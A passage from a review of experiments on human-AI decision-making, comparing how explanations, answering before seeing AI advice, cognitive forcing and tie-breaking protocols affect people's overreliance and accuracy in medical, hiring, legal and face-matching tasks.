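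The analysis of revisions covers only the two-step cells, so it can't show whether persuasion depends on the procedure.

The broader claim that explanations often fail to help has stronger support. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that they sometimes improved performance but quite often had no effect or even reduced it. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to understand the AI.

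### Trust among the ECG readers

The ECG readers rated their trust in AI for reading ECGs before the first case and after the last. Trust rose significantly in the two-step group (p = 0.016) but not in the one-step group (p = 0.078). This difference alone does not show that answering first builds trust, because the two-step group's larger rise may partly reflect a lower starting point. Trust differed more between the groups before the experiment (p = 0.090) than after it, when it was nearly identical (p = 0.787).

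In the student-dropout experiment, people who saw explanations reported 0.25 points more trust under the two-step procedure, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The ECG study doesn't contradict this, because with groups of 21 and 23 readers it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference that size. It also provides no information about whether explanations and procedure interact in their effect on trust, because everyone had seen explanations for all 20 cases before giving their final rating.

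Readers' opinions of the explanations mattered more than when they saw the advice. Cabitza and colleagues averaged each reader's ratings of how comprehensible, appropriate and useful the explanations were. This score correlated more strongly with final trust (0.71) than with initial trust (0.27), and its correlation with how often the reader changed a diagnosis was 0.57. Good explanations may build trust, but readers who came to like the AI for other reasons may also have rated its explanations generously. The ratings hardly differed between the two procedures.

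### Keeping the advice away from the decision-maker

*Five Degrees of Separation* compared both procedures with a "displaced" protocol, in which the doctors never see the AI's advice. One doctor judges the case alone, and that diagnosis stands if the AI agrees with it. Otherwise, a second doctor, also working alone, makes the final diagnosis.

The team simulated this protocol by drawing pairs of doctors at random from existing data. They used the ECG readings, an enlarged set of knee readings from 14 radiologists, a study in which 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and a study in which 256 participants assessed short endoscopy videos.

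| | Knee MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| One-step | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Two-step | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displaced | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The displaced protocol came first in three of the four tasks and did worse than the AI alone in the fourth. If h is the doctors' accuracy, p is the AI's, and all their errors are independent, then for a yes/no question:

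accuracy = h·p + (1 − h)·p·h + h·(1 − p)·h

The three terms cover the cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second doctor sides with it, and where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees. If doctors are right 85% of the time, an AI that is right only 70% of the time would raise accuracy to 90%. If doctors are right 54% of the time, as in the ECG study, the formula gives 64% with the same AI, because the second opinion is little better than chance. For endoscopy, the team's formula predicted 89% but the simulation gave 85%, perhaps because doctors often find the same videos difficult.

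These results are less precise than they appear. The team calculated the displaced protocol's confidence interval from the number of simulated runs, so more runs would narrow it even if the number of doctors stayed the same. The protocol also uses more labour. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, so 100 scans would take 132 readings by radiologists. Part of the gain comes from adding a second radiologist.

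The re-analysis changes the practical lesson of the 2023 study, since AI-first is no longer the obvious choice for knee scans. It adds nothing on the joint effect of explanation and procedure because it averages over explanations. For knee scans, the original two-step results were 85% without heat maps and 78% with them, but the re-analysis gives a single figure of 77%, which makes the two-step procedure look poor in general. The two additional radiologists don't explain the drop well, since they would have had to be right only about half the time to pull the original two-step average down from 81% to 77%.

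*Beyond AI advice* provides independent evidence for the tie-breaking rule, from a similar simulation with ten existing datasets. The rule beat ordinary AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI correctly contradicted someone's first answer, people who saw the advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. Tie-breakers were worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers (47% against 80%), but the AI was right more often than not.

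Explanations didn't close this gap. In 16 further comparisons where people also saw an explanation, the tie-breaking rule was clearly more accurate in 11 and about equal in two. It was less accurate in three, all of them on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. Like the ECG result, this suggests that displacement works only if people are reasonably good at the task.

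### Adjustable recommendations

*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on explaining an AI's reasoning to users and letting them adjust its recommendations, which the paper calls decision control. Decision control increased users' trust, understanding and compliance with the recommendations.

Explanations helped people retrace the AI's reasoning but also made the task more complex. Whether they helped overall depended on how well the person coped with complex tasks, a cognitive ability that researchers can't assign at random. For some users, explanations could reduce trust, understanding and compliance. The abstract presents the effects of control and explanations separately and mentions no interaction between them.

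Decision control and the order of judgment and advice can change independently. Suppose the student-support office shows an officer a student's file with the AI's estimate of an 85% dropout risk, and the officer may lower it to 60%. The officer controls the output but has recorded no judgment before seeing the estimate. If the officer instead had to enter an estimate first, but the AI's 85% went into the record regardless, the officer would have judged first and had no control. The one-step and two-step procedures both leave the final decision to the person, so they differ in order but not in this kind of control.

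Adjustability also makes compliance harder to measure. An officer who lowers the risk estimate to 60% and then accepts it has complied with the edited recommendation but departed from the original. Compliance could therefore rise because people trust the AI more, or because they have edited its advice to be closer to their own opinion.

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) varied control over the AI's recommendation while keeping the order of steps fixed. All 181 participants rated three job applicants, giving a first rating, seeing the AI's recommendation and then giving a final rating. One group received ordinary advice. A second could first set the AI's priorities, such as how much weight to give work experience, although these settings secretly had no effect. A third was told that a colleague had used the AI to produce the recommendation,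 and a fourth that an experienced colleague had checked it.

People with ordinary advice moved on average only 6% of the way towards the recommendation. Those who could set priorities moved 30%, but this difference was not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.0125 (p = 0.023). The group whose advice a colleague had checked moved 33%, and only this group differed significantly from the group with ordinary advice. Everyone answered before seeing the recommendation, so order can't explain these differences. The experiment did not vary explanations, so it can't show whether letting people set priorities changes the effect of explanations.

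Zysk and colleagues point out that the group with the least control in their hiring study, which received ordinary advice, resembled the high-control condition of Westphal and colleagues. "Control" can thus mean either freedom to depart from a recommendation or influence over how the AI produces it. Every participant in the dropout, knee and ECG experiments already had control in the first sense. To learn whether explanations work differently when participants have control, when they have given a first answer, or only when both conditions hold, researchers would have to cross all three factors in an experiment with eight cells.

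## Experiments that compare explanations and procedures as alternatives

Many researchers have tested explanations and decision procedures in the same experiment without testing every combination of the two. Some give one group an explanation and another group a two-step procedure, as alternative ways to improve on plain advice. Others combine the two and compare the combination with something simpler.

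In the earlier student-support example, explanations raised overreliance in the one-step procedure, but combining them with a first answer produced the lowest rate. An office that did not test this combination would drop explanations as harmful and miss the best design. An office that compared only the full package with plain one-step advice would see overreliance fall by 15 points but would not know why. In this example, the explanation added 10 points, the first answer removed 5, and their interaction removed another 20. The total would be the same if the explanation removed 10 points and the first answer removed 5, with no interaction.

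### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind. 1,156 online workers estimated the risk that a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, and another 732 estimated the risk that a borrower would default. Each read 40 short profiles and gave estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. The advice came from a risk model trained on real records, and the explanation listed the features that most raised or lowered the model's estimate.

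The score for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75. The table gives average scores, first for defendants and then for borrowers.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step procedure | 0.774; 0.802 | Not significantly different from no explanation |
| Two-step procedure | 0.782; 0.813 | Missing |

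In the two tasks, people without advice scored 0.750 and 0.757, and the model alone scored 0.803 and 0.823. The two-step procedure produced the best human scores in both tasks, but its advantage over plain one-step advice was tiny, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019. These p-values match a test that treats each person's 40 estimates as independent. If only 2% of the variation in scores came from differences between people, the p-values would rise to about 0.13 and 0.08. Still, the result is more credible because it appeared in both tasks.

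The two-step group may have done better because it learned from the model. Its first estimates, made before the model's number for that profile appeared, scored 0.772 and 0.799, well above the scores of people who never saw the model and almost as good as those of the one-step group, who could see the number when they made their estimates. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's answers to earlier profiles trained people to judge later ones. An explanation might have sped up this learning by pointing out which features matter, or it might have added nothing for people who were already learning from the model's answers. The experiment can't show which, because no group received an explanation and also followed the two-step procedure.

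The two-step group also came closest to treating Black and white defendants alike. Compared with the model's estimates, people with plain one-step advice rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points higher than white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points in the two-step group. Among people who saw explanations, the gap remained significant. Explanations also had no consistent effect on whether people recognised good advice. People who saw them followed the model's better predictions more closely for borrowers but less closely for defendants.

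### Cognitive forcing with explained advice

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing something already low in carbohydrates.

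Two versions of the interface showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each substitute. One also displayed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Three other versions included the same explanation but used cognitive forcing. One made people answer first, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one made them click a button to see it. The figures below are rates of overreliance in choosing which ingredient to remove.

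| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | Missing | 64% |
| First answer, 30-second wait or advice on request | Missing | 48% |

The 16-point drop (p = 0.003) is therefore the effect of forcing on people who also see an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues designed the forcing versions to make people engage with the explanations, and that may be why they worked. But people who have had time to form their own view have a reason to reject bad advice whether or not it comes with an explanation. If that alone explained the drop, forcing would have helped just as much without explanations, a condition the experiment did not include.

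The 48% figure also pools three procedures, only one of which is the two-step procedure. The team found no significant differences among the three, but this doesn't establish that they work equally well. The meal study is good evidence for forcing in general but weaker evidence for asking people to answer first. This weakens its apparent conflict with the student-dropout experiment, where the two-step procedure raised overreliance.

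Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy. People chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. On the questions where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% achieved by people who had no AI. These questions made up a quarter of the total, so accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. For the full decision, which included choosing the substitute, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

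The paper gives only partial support for a second finding it is often cited for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them lower on trust (3.72 against 3.91) and on how much they would like to use the system (3.62 against 3.78), but not significantly. The differences in these two ratings were significant only among the half of participants with more "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Trust in that group was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without it, while in the other half it was 3.93 either way.

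Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. That would happen even if each person trusted all the designs equally, because more trusting people follow more advice, including bad advice. The correlation alone is therefore poor evidence of a trade-off between a design's popularity and its effectiveness.

The evidence that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking is also weak. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half of the sample who enjoy thinking more and from 50% to 37% in the other half. Only the first drop was significant, but the two drops differed by 7 points, with a standard error of about 11.

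### Explanations that leave some of the work undone

Cognitive forcing can also be part of the explanation itself. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) report two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one.

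| | No explanation | Full explanation | Partial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure used in the experiments | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| A different procedure | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, although the results varied with people's need for cognition and the difficulty of the task. The gap in the explanation is meant to make people think, much as requiring them to answer first is. But a partial explanation also contains less that could persuade someone of a wrong answer, which could reduce overreliance without any extra thinking.

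Adding a two-step procedure would help distinguish these possibilities. If partial explanations work by getting people to think for themselves, they should lose much of their advantage among people who have already worked out an answer. If they work by being less persuasive, the advantage should remain.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing strategies in single sessions. People who use a system every day may learn, without much thought, to fill the gap in an explanation or click through a required first answer.

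### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical proposal, called evaluative AI, is for the system to show evidence for and against each option and leave the person to weigh it, without recommending an answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 302 people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price.

They calculated the "weight of evidence" that each feature x of a house provides for a price category h:

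weight = log( P(x | h) / P(x | not h) )

For example, if 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses have excellent construction, excellent construction has a weight of log 3 in favour of a high price. A feature that is less common among high-priced houses than among others has a negative weight, so it counts against a high price.

One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about the price it recommended. Another saw the same evidence but was not told the recommendation or which price the evidence was about. The evaluative AI group saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. This is a different 2×2 grid, whose factors are whether the recommendation is visible and how many options the evidence covers.

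| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the AI's predicted price | Overreliance 74%, underreliance 18% | Overreliance 54%, underreliance 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices | Missing | Overreliance 53%, underreliance 24% |

For people who never saw a recommendation, these figures only measure how often their answers matched or differed from the AI's hidden prediction. Some of the answers would have matched without any help, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it could not measure how many.

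Evaluative AI helped people tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. People who used it agreed with correct predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the recommendation and 5 for those who saw only the unlabelled evidence. The evaluative AI group also scored slightly better on a measure that combines accuracy and confidence (0.27, against 0.29 and 0.30, where lower is better) and took no longer.

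Evaluative AI differs from an ordinary explained recommendation in that it hides the recommendation and shows all the evidence. The missing condition, which would show a recommendation with all the evidence, would test whether both changes are necessary. If people stop reading the evidence once they see a recommendation, the results would be similar to those for an ordinary explained recommendation. If they keep reading, the results might be closer to those for evaluative AI, and designers wouldn't have to hide the recommendation.

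The experiment also favoured designs that weaken people's reliance on the AI, because its predictions were wrong for half of the 12 houses. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, those given a recommendation would have accepted 66 correct predictions in 100 decisions, compared with 60 for those using evaluative AI. Rejecting wrong predictions could have added at most 5 right answers in the first group and 9 in the second, so evaluative AI would probably have lost its advantage in accuracy.

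Hiding the recommendation doesn't always remove its influence either, because people can easily work out what the AI would have recommended when the evidence all points one way. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, the evidence clearly favoured a medium price, and everyone using evaluative AI chose it, but the correct answer was high.

### Checking a claim piece by piece

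*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) combined an explanation with a more structured decision procedure. Its 233 participants used Wikipedia documents to decide whether ten claims were true. Each claim had three parts. For example, one claim was that a named agreement is a treaty, that it extends the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The AI checked the three parts separately and combined the results, and it was correct on seven of the ten claims.

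The paper compares a "one-step" workflow, in which people first judged the claim as a whole, with a "multi-step" workflow, in which they judged each part in turn. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so all the groups used what this report calls a two-step procedure. The explanation was the AI's breakdown of the claim into three parts, with its verdict on each. The rates below come from the published accuracy for each claim.

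| | AI's verdict only | AI's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Person judges the whole claim | Overreliance 66%, underreliance 14% | Overreliance 76%, underreliance 14% |
| Person judges each part | Missing | Overreliance 66%, underreliance 20% |

Explanations seem to have raised overreliance by 10 points, and judging each part seems to have brought it back down. He and colleagues infer that the piece-by-piece procedure can reduce the overreliance that the explanation causes. This is a claim about an interaction, and it depends on a condition missing from the experiment, in which people judge each part and see only the AI's verdict. If overreliance in that condition were 56%, the explanation would add 10 points under either procedure, and the two effects would add up. If it were 66%, the explanation would not raise overreliance among people who judged each part, as the inference requires,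 and the interaction would be −10 points.

The changes in overreliance also depend on only three claims for which the AI gave wrong verdicts. Among people who saw the explanation, judging each part raised accuracy from 8% to 26% on one of these claims and from 50% to 63% on another, but made no difference on the third.

Overall accuracy was 71% in the simplest version, 67% with the explanation, and 66% with both the explanation and the piece-by-piece procedure. A fourth group also had to rate how useful each document was, a step meant as cognitive forcing. Its accuracy was 62%, its underreliance rose to 26%, and its members found the task more mentally demanding than the other groups did. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the four versions at the study's strict threshold of 0.017.

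### Six kinds of support after plain advice

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of supporting people who had already seen the AI's advice. The 108 participants, 18 for each kind of support, answered 20 questions about which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each question, they chose a meal on their own, saw the AI's choice and could change their answer, then received the support and could change their answer again. The support was a written explanation, labels on the picture, confidence scores, a request to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, questions to reflect on, or a chart of past performance.

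| | No explanation | Explanation or other support |
|---|---|---|
| One-step procedure | Missing | Missing |
| Two-step procedure | Everyone | The same people, immediately afterwards |

The results for plain advice are the most informative because they combine all 2,160 decisions. People switched to the AI's answer in 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where it wrongly contradicted their first answer, and in 200 of the 481 cases (42%) where it rightly did so. People in a two-step procedure were thus no better than chance at recognising when to change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, far below the AI's 77.5%.

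The comparison of the six kinds of support is much less reliable. Everyone received the support along with another chance to reconsider, and no group had that extra chance alone. Accuracy improved significantly with confidence scores, but a language model had estimated the person's own confidence using a prompt that contained the correct answer to the current question, so the displayed number may have revealed some of the answer.

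The paper is also inconsistent about which support produced some of the effects. It reports a significant drop in trust (p = 0.032), which the text links to the reflective questions but the table links to the performance chart. In either case, the drop is hard to interpret because participants answered questions about AI systems they already used, such as ChatGPT, beforehand and about the meal adviser afterwards. They may simply have trusted the meal adviser less than the AI they had chosen themselves.

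### Choosing a package and improving one

Such comparisons can be enough for choosing between finished products. A fact-checking organisation with the same task, AI and type of user as He and colleagues would have good reason to choose the simplest of their four versions, which was significantly more accurate than the others. But if it already had the version with explanations and piece-by-piece judgments, it couldn't tell whether to remove only the explanations, because piece-by-piece judgments without explanations were the one combination nobody tested.

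Adding the missing group makes it possible to estimate the interaction, but the estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. With a fourth group of similar size, Green and Chen's experiment on defendants would have had 80% power only for an interaction of at least about 0.015, nearly twice the 0.008 advantage of the two-step procedure. Even 0.015 is optimistic, because it is calculated as if each person's estimates were independent.

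## Experiments that change only the order of judgment and advice

These experiments vary when people see the AI's advice and keep the explanation the same for everyone. Each can therefore measure the effect of asking people for their own answer first, either with explanations or without them, but not whether explanations change that effect. An order effect measured without explanations may disappear or reverse once a developer adds them.

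### When the advice includes reasons

Yan's experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university is the most detailed. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of a panel of seven experts.

GPT-4 drafted the AI's recommendations, and Yan edited them into fixed texts. Every scenario had a sound recommendation and a misleading one, which contained one central error but sounded just as professional. Trainees with AI advice got six of each, and half of them got sound advice on the scenarios where the other half got misleading advice. Every recommendation included a rationale as well as a plan, so the experiment can't show how order affects responses to advice without an explanation.

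Yan assigned 80 people to judge first, 80 to see the recommendation first and 80 to work without AI, then excluded 22 who failed an attention check or rushed. The table shows the final answers of the two groups with AI.

| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: some other wrong answer | 20.7% | 16.0% |
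| Sound advice: right answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, judging before seeing it nearly doubled the odds of a right answer (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The odds ratio hardly changed when Yan put the excluded people back in (1.81) or left out any one scenario (1.86 to 1.98). Judging first improved the choice of both plan and rationale.

When the advice was sound, the two groups didn't differ significantly (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.60 to 1.13). This doesn't show that judging first is harmless with good advice, and Yan says that the experiment was not designed to establish equivalence. The lower end of the interval corresponds to a loss of roughly 12 percentage points. Let w be the share of advice that is misleading and L the loss in points when advice is sound. With a gain of 16 points on misleading advice, judging first raises accuracy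 overall if

16w > L(1 − w), so w > L / (L + 16)

If L is 1 point, as in the raw percentages, judging first helps overall once 6% of the advice is misleading. If L is 12 points, judging first helps overall only when more than 43% of the advice is misleading. The experiment is compatible with either value of L, so it doesn't show whether trainees using a fairly reliable AI should judge first.

The groups differed in more than order. People who saw the recommendation first gave an answer, read a prompt to look at the scenario and options again, and then gave a final answer. The group that judged first got no such prompt. Rereading should have helped the recommendation-first group catch mistakes. If so, they would have done even worse with a one-step procedure. But these trainees had already recorded an answer influenced by the advice, and may have been reluctant to change it.

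Some of the judge-first group's revisions went against the advice. After sound advice, 19.5% of the group's answers changed from wrong to right and 65.2% ended up right, so at least 45.7% were right at first. After misleading advice, 10.3% changed from right to wrong and 53.5% ended up right, so at most 63.8% were right at first. Since first answers came before any advice, they should have been about equally accurate in both cases. The 18-point gap must therefore come from people who gave up right answers after sound advice or corrected themselves after misleading advice. On average, about 9% of answers moved against the advice in this way, nearly as many as the 10.3% that changed from right to wrong after misleading advice. Some people were probably just unsure and changed their minds on a second look.

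In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. These physicians also diagnosed best when they received the AI's advice after making a first diagnosis. They did less well when the advice appeared together with the clinical information, and worst without advice. Those who diagnosed first engaged more actively with the AI's reasoning, so this result too seems to apply to advice that comes with reasons.

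These physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. Strong commitment to a first diagnosis would have prevented that gain. The recordings also showed that they processed the clinical information more thoroughly, which supports the cognitive-forcing account more directly than Yan's data do. However, Yin and colleagues varied when the advice came, not how thoroughly the physicians processed the information, so they can't be sure that thoroughness caused the improvement. Talking through a case may also make a first diagnosis more considered than it would be in a busy clinic.

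### When the advice comes without reasons

Four years before Yan's study, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave a probability for each finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more, but it gave no reasons. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

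Final diagnoses matched the AI's for 91% of findings in the one-step procedure and 89% in the two-step procedure. Agreement was bound to be high, because only about 7% of the findings were present and the radiologists' and the AI's answers were both usually "no". The gap was wider for findings that the AI had flagged, of which radiologists reported 71% in the one-step procedure and 65% in the two-step procedure.

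The 60% threshold offers a further test, because a finding rated at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one rated at 59%, but only the first gets a triangle. The chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped by 24 points at the threshold in the one-step procedure and by 11 points in the two-step procedure. The two-step radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers, so most of their jump probably reflects differences between the findings that happened to fall on each side of the threshold. Those differences would also contribute to the one-step group's jump. The 13-point gap between the two jumps is therefore a better estimate than the full 24 points of how much more the triangle influenced radiologists who saw it at once.

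That influence had little effect on overall accuracy, which was 91% in the one-step procedure and 90% in the two-step procedure, compared with 94% for the AI alone. On the findings where radiologists are least likely to disagree about the correct answer, those using the one-step procedure were more accurate than those using the two-step procedure when the AI was right (96% vs. 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% vs. 66%). The groups had only eight and 11 people, so either difference could be due to chance.

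The radiologists called the AI useful for 36% of images in the one-step procedure, compared with 17% in the two-step procedure, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). The gap grew from under 10 percentage points in the first five images to about 30 in the last five. They were also somewhat more willing to use such a tool at work after the one-step procedure (4.2 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale), but this difference wasn't significant either. The ECG readers' trust ratings suggested the opposite pattern, though trust isn't the same as usefulness. The two studies also differed in many ways, including that only the ECG readers had seen explanations.

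A study of mock trials is weaker evidence for judging before seeing the AI's advice than it first appears. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness testimonies and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A simulated AI rated the probability "high" or "low" without giving reasons. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group gave a judgment, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave a judgment with the rating no longer on the screen.

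In the third case, where the advice was wrong, 66% of the judge-first group judged accurately before seeing the advice, compared with 37% of the AI-first group. This shows that wrong advice makes judgments less accurate, which would be true in any order. In the two cases with correct advice, 63% of the AI-first group judged both accurately, compared with 35% of the judge-first group before they saw the advice.

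At the step where both groups saw the AI's wrong rating, 43% of the judge-first group and 34% of the AI-first group were accurate (p = 0.26). The difference in their final answers was just as inconclusive, with 43% and 37% accurate. People who had judged accurately on their own often moved toward the AI's rating when it differed from theirs, but seldom adopted it fully. Of the 150 participants, only 25 ended this step with the AI's wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium".

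Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases, three wrong ratings and clearer testimonies, and got the same result. Judgments made before any advice were more accurate than those made after wrong advice. But when the wrong ratings were on the screen, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group were accurate in all three of those cases. This is fairly good evidence that judging first gives little protection in this task, although the two groups could still differ by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

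Two other experiments, whose abstracts mention no explanations, also leave the benefit of judging first in doubt. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a large online sample tried to spot deepfakes. AI advice improved their performance, but it made no difference whether the advice came with the task or after a first evaluation. In a computational model of their decisions, people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed with what they expected of its ability.

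In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, using both procedures in random order. The two-step procedure helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make diagnoses of difficult cases worse. The one-step procedure could lead to overreliance in simpler cases.

### Advice on request or only on disagreement

Designers can also delay advice with or without asking people for their own answer first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several such arrangements in three online experiments. Participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model supplied the advice, "match" or "mismatch", and was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

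In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed it for 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When people had to ask for the advice, they did slightly worse if the AI was right (odds ratio 0.87, p = 0.049) and somewhat better if it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

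People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. But they probably asked about pairs they found hard, where they had little reason to prefer their own answer, so this difference doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting. Only the comparison of the two arrangements as a whole avoids this problem, because the participants did not choose which pairs came with automatic advice.

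The second experiment, with 77 people, varied whether a percentage for the similarity of the two faces appeared automatically or on request. The AI's answer was always visible. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the AI called any pair above 60% a match. The percentage works more like a confidence score than an explanation.

Whether the score appeared automatically or only on request made no difference to overall accuracy. People requested it for 12% of pairs when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. When the advice was correct, they were less accurate if they had asked for the score than if it had appeared automatically (odds ratio 0.70). Kokje and colleagues think that people asked when they already doubted the AI and that the score didn't change their minds. They also conclude that similarity scores are harmful because participants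 in this experiment did worse than those in the first, but the two experiments had different participants.

In the third experiment, 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with AI advice visible from the start, and 40 with advice shown only if it contradicted their first answer. The advice came without explanations. Accuracy was 93.2% when advice was shown only on disagreement and 92.3% when it was visible from the start, but the difference was not significant.

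Kokje and colleagues report less overreliance when advice appears only if a person's first answer differs from the AI's, but they count only the pairs for which the advice appeared. If someone's first answer matches the AI's wrong answer, no advice appears and the answer stays wrong. This happened for 26% of the pairs on which the AI was wrong. On the other 74%, people first gave a different answer from the AI's, then switched to its wrong answer for 16% of them, which is another 12% of all the pairs on which the AI was wrong. Under the definition used for the other experiments, overreliance was therefore 38%, compared with 28% when the advice was visible from the start. Underreliance was 4% when advice appeared only on disagreement and 6% when it was visible from the start.

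Excluding the mistakes that people made on their own would be fair only if such mistakes could also be excluded from the 28%, but nobody knows which ones they are. When all mistakes are counted, advice on disagreement made people less accurate when the AI was wrong (odds ratio 0.53) and more accurate when it was right (odds ratio 1.48). The result for when the AI was wrong is based on only nine face pairs.

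### Time and learning

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice adds fairly little time. The veterinary radiologists spent an average of 189 seconds per image in the one-step procedure and 191 in the two-step procedure, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a sizeable difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians who used AI as a first or second opinion, cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the AI second (p = 0.11). Excluding six clinicians in the second-opinion group who did not follow the instructions raised that group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. The higher average better describes the procedure as designed, but the 688-second average keeps the randomised groups intact and may better describe what happens when busy people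 use the procedure.

There is little evidence so far that people who judge first do better later without AI, as they might if judging first makes them think and so learn more. Yan's trainees judged six new scenarios without AI about two weeks later. The judge-first group was right 47% of the time and the recommendation-first group 41%, a difference that was not significant. The group that had never used AI was right 45% of the time.

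*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a larger test in which 552 American adults practised checking ten health claims with an AI that was always right. Some saw the AI's answer first, and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims using evidence cards but no AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.62 to 1.00). The two versions also differed in whether people committed to an answer, could revise it and received feedback, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

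### How the order effects compare

The table gives the effect of judging first, or of delaying the advice, compared with showing it at once.

| Task | Explanation shown | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching scenarios | Yes, a written rationale | 16 points more accurate | No clear difference | More accurate, with half the advice misleading |
| Physicians' diagnoses | Apparently, since physicians engaged with the AI's reasoning | Better at telling right advice from wrong | Gained more from good advice that contradicted them | More accurate |
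| X-rays of dogs | No, only a probability | 4 points more accurate, on the clearest findings | 2 points less accurate, on the clearest findings | No clear difference |
| Defendants (two experiments) | No | No clear difference with the advice on screen | Not tested with the advice on screen | – |
| Faces, advice on request | No | No clear difference | Slightly less accurate | No clear difference |
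| Faces, similarity score on request | No, only a score | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Faces, advice on disagreement | No | 9 points less accurate | 2 points more accurate | No clear difference |
| Deepfakes | None mentioned | – | – | No difference |
| Swallowing disorders | None mentioned | – | – | Better or worse, depending on difficulty |

### Why the results disagree

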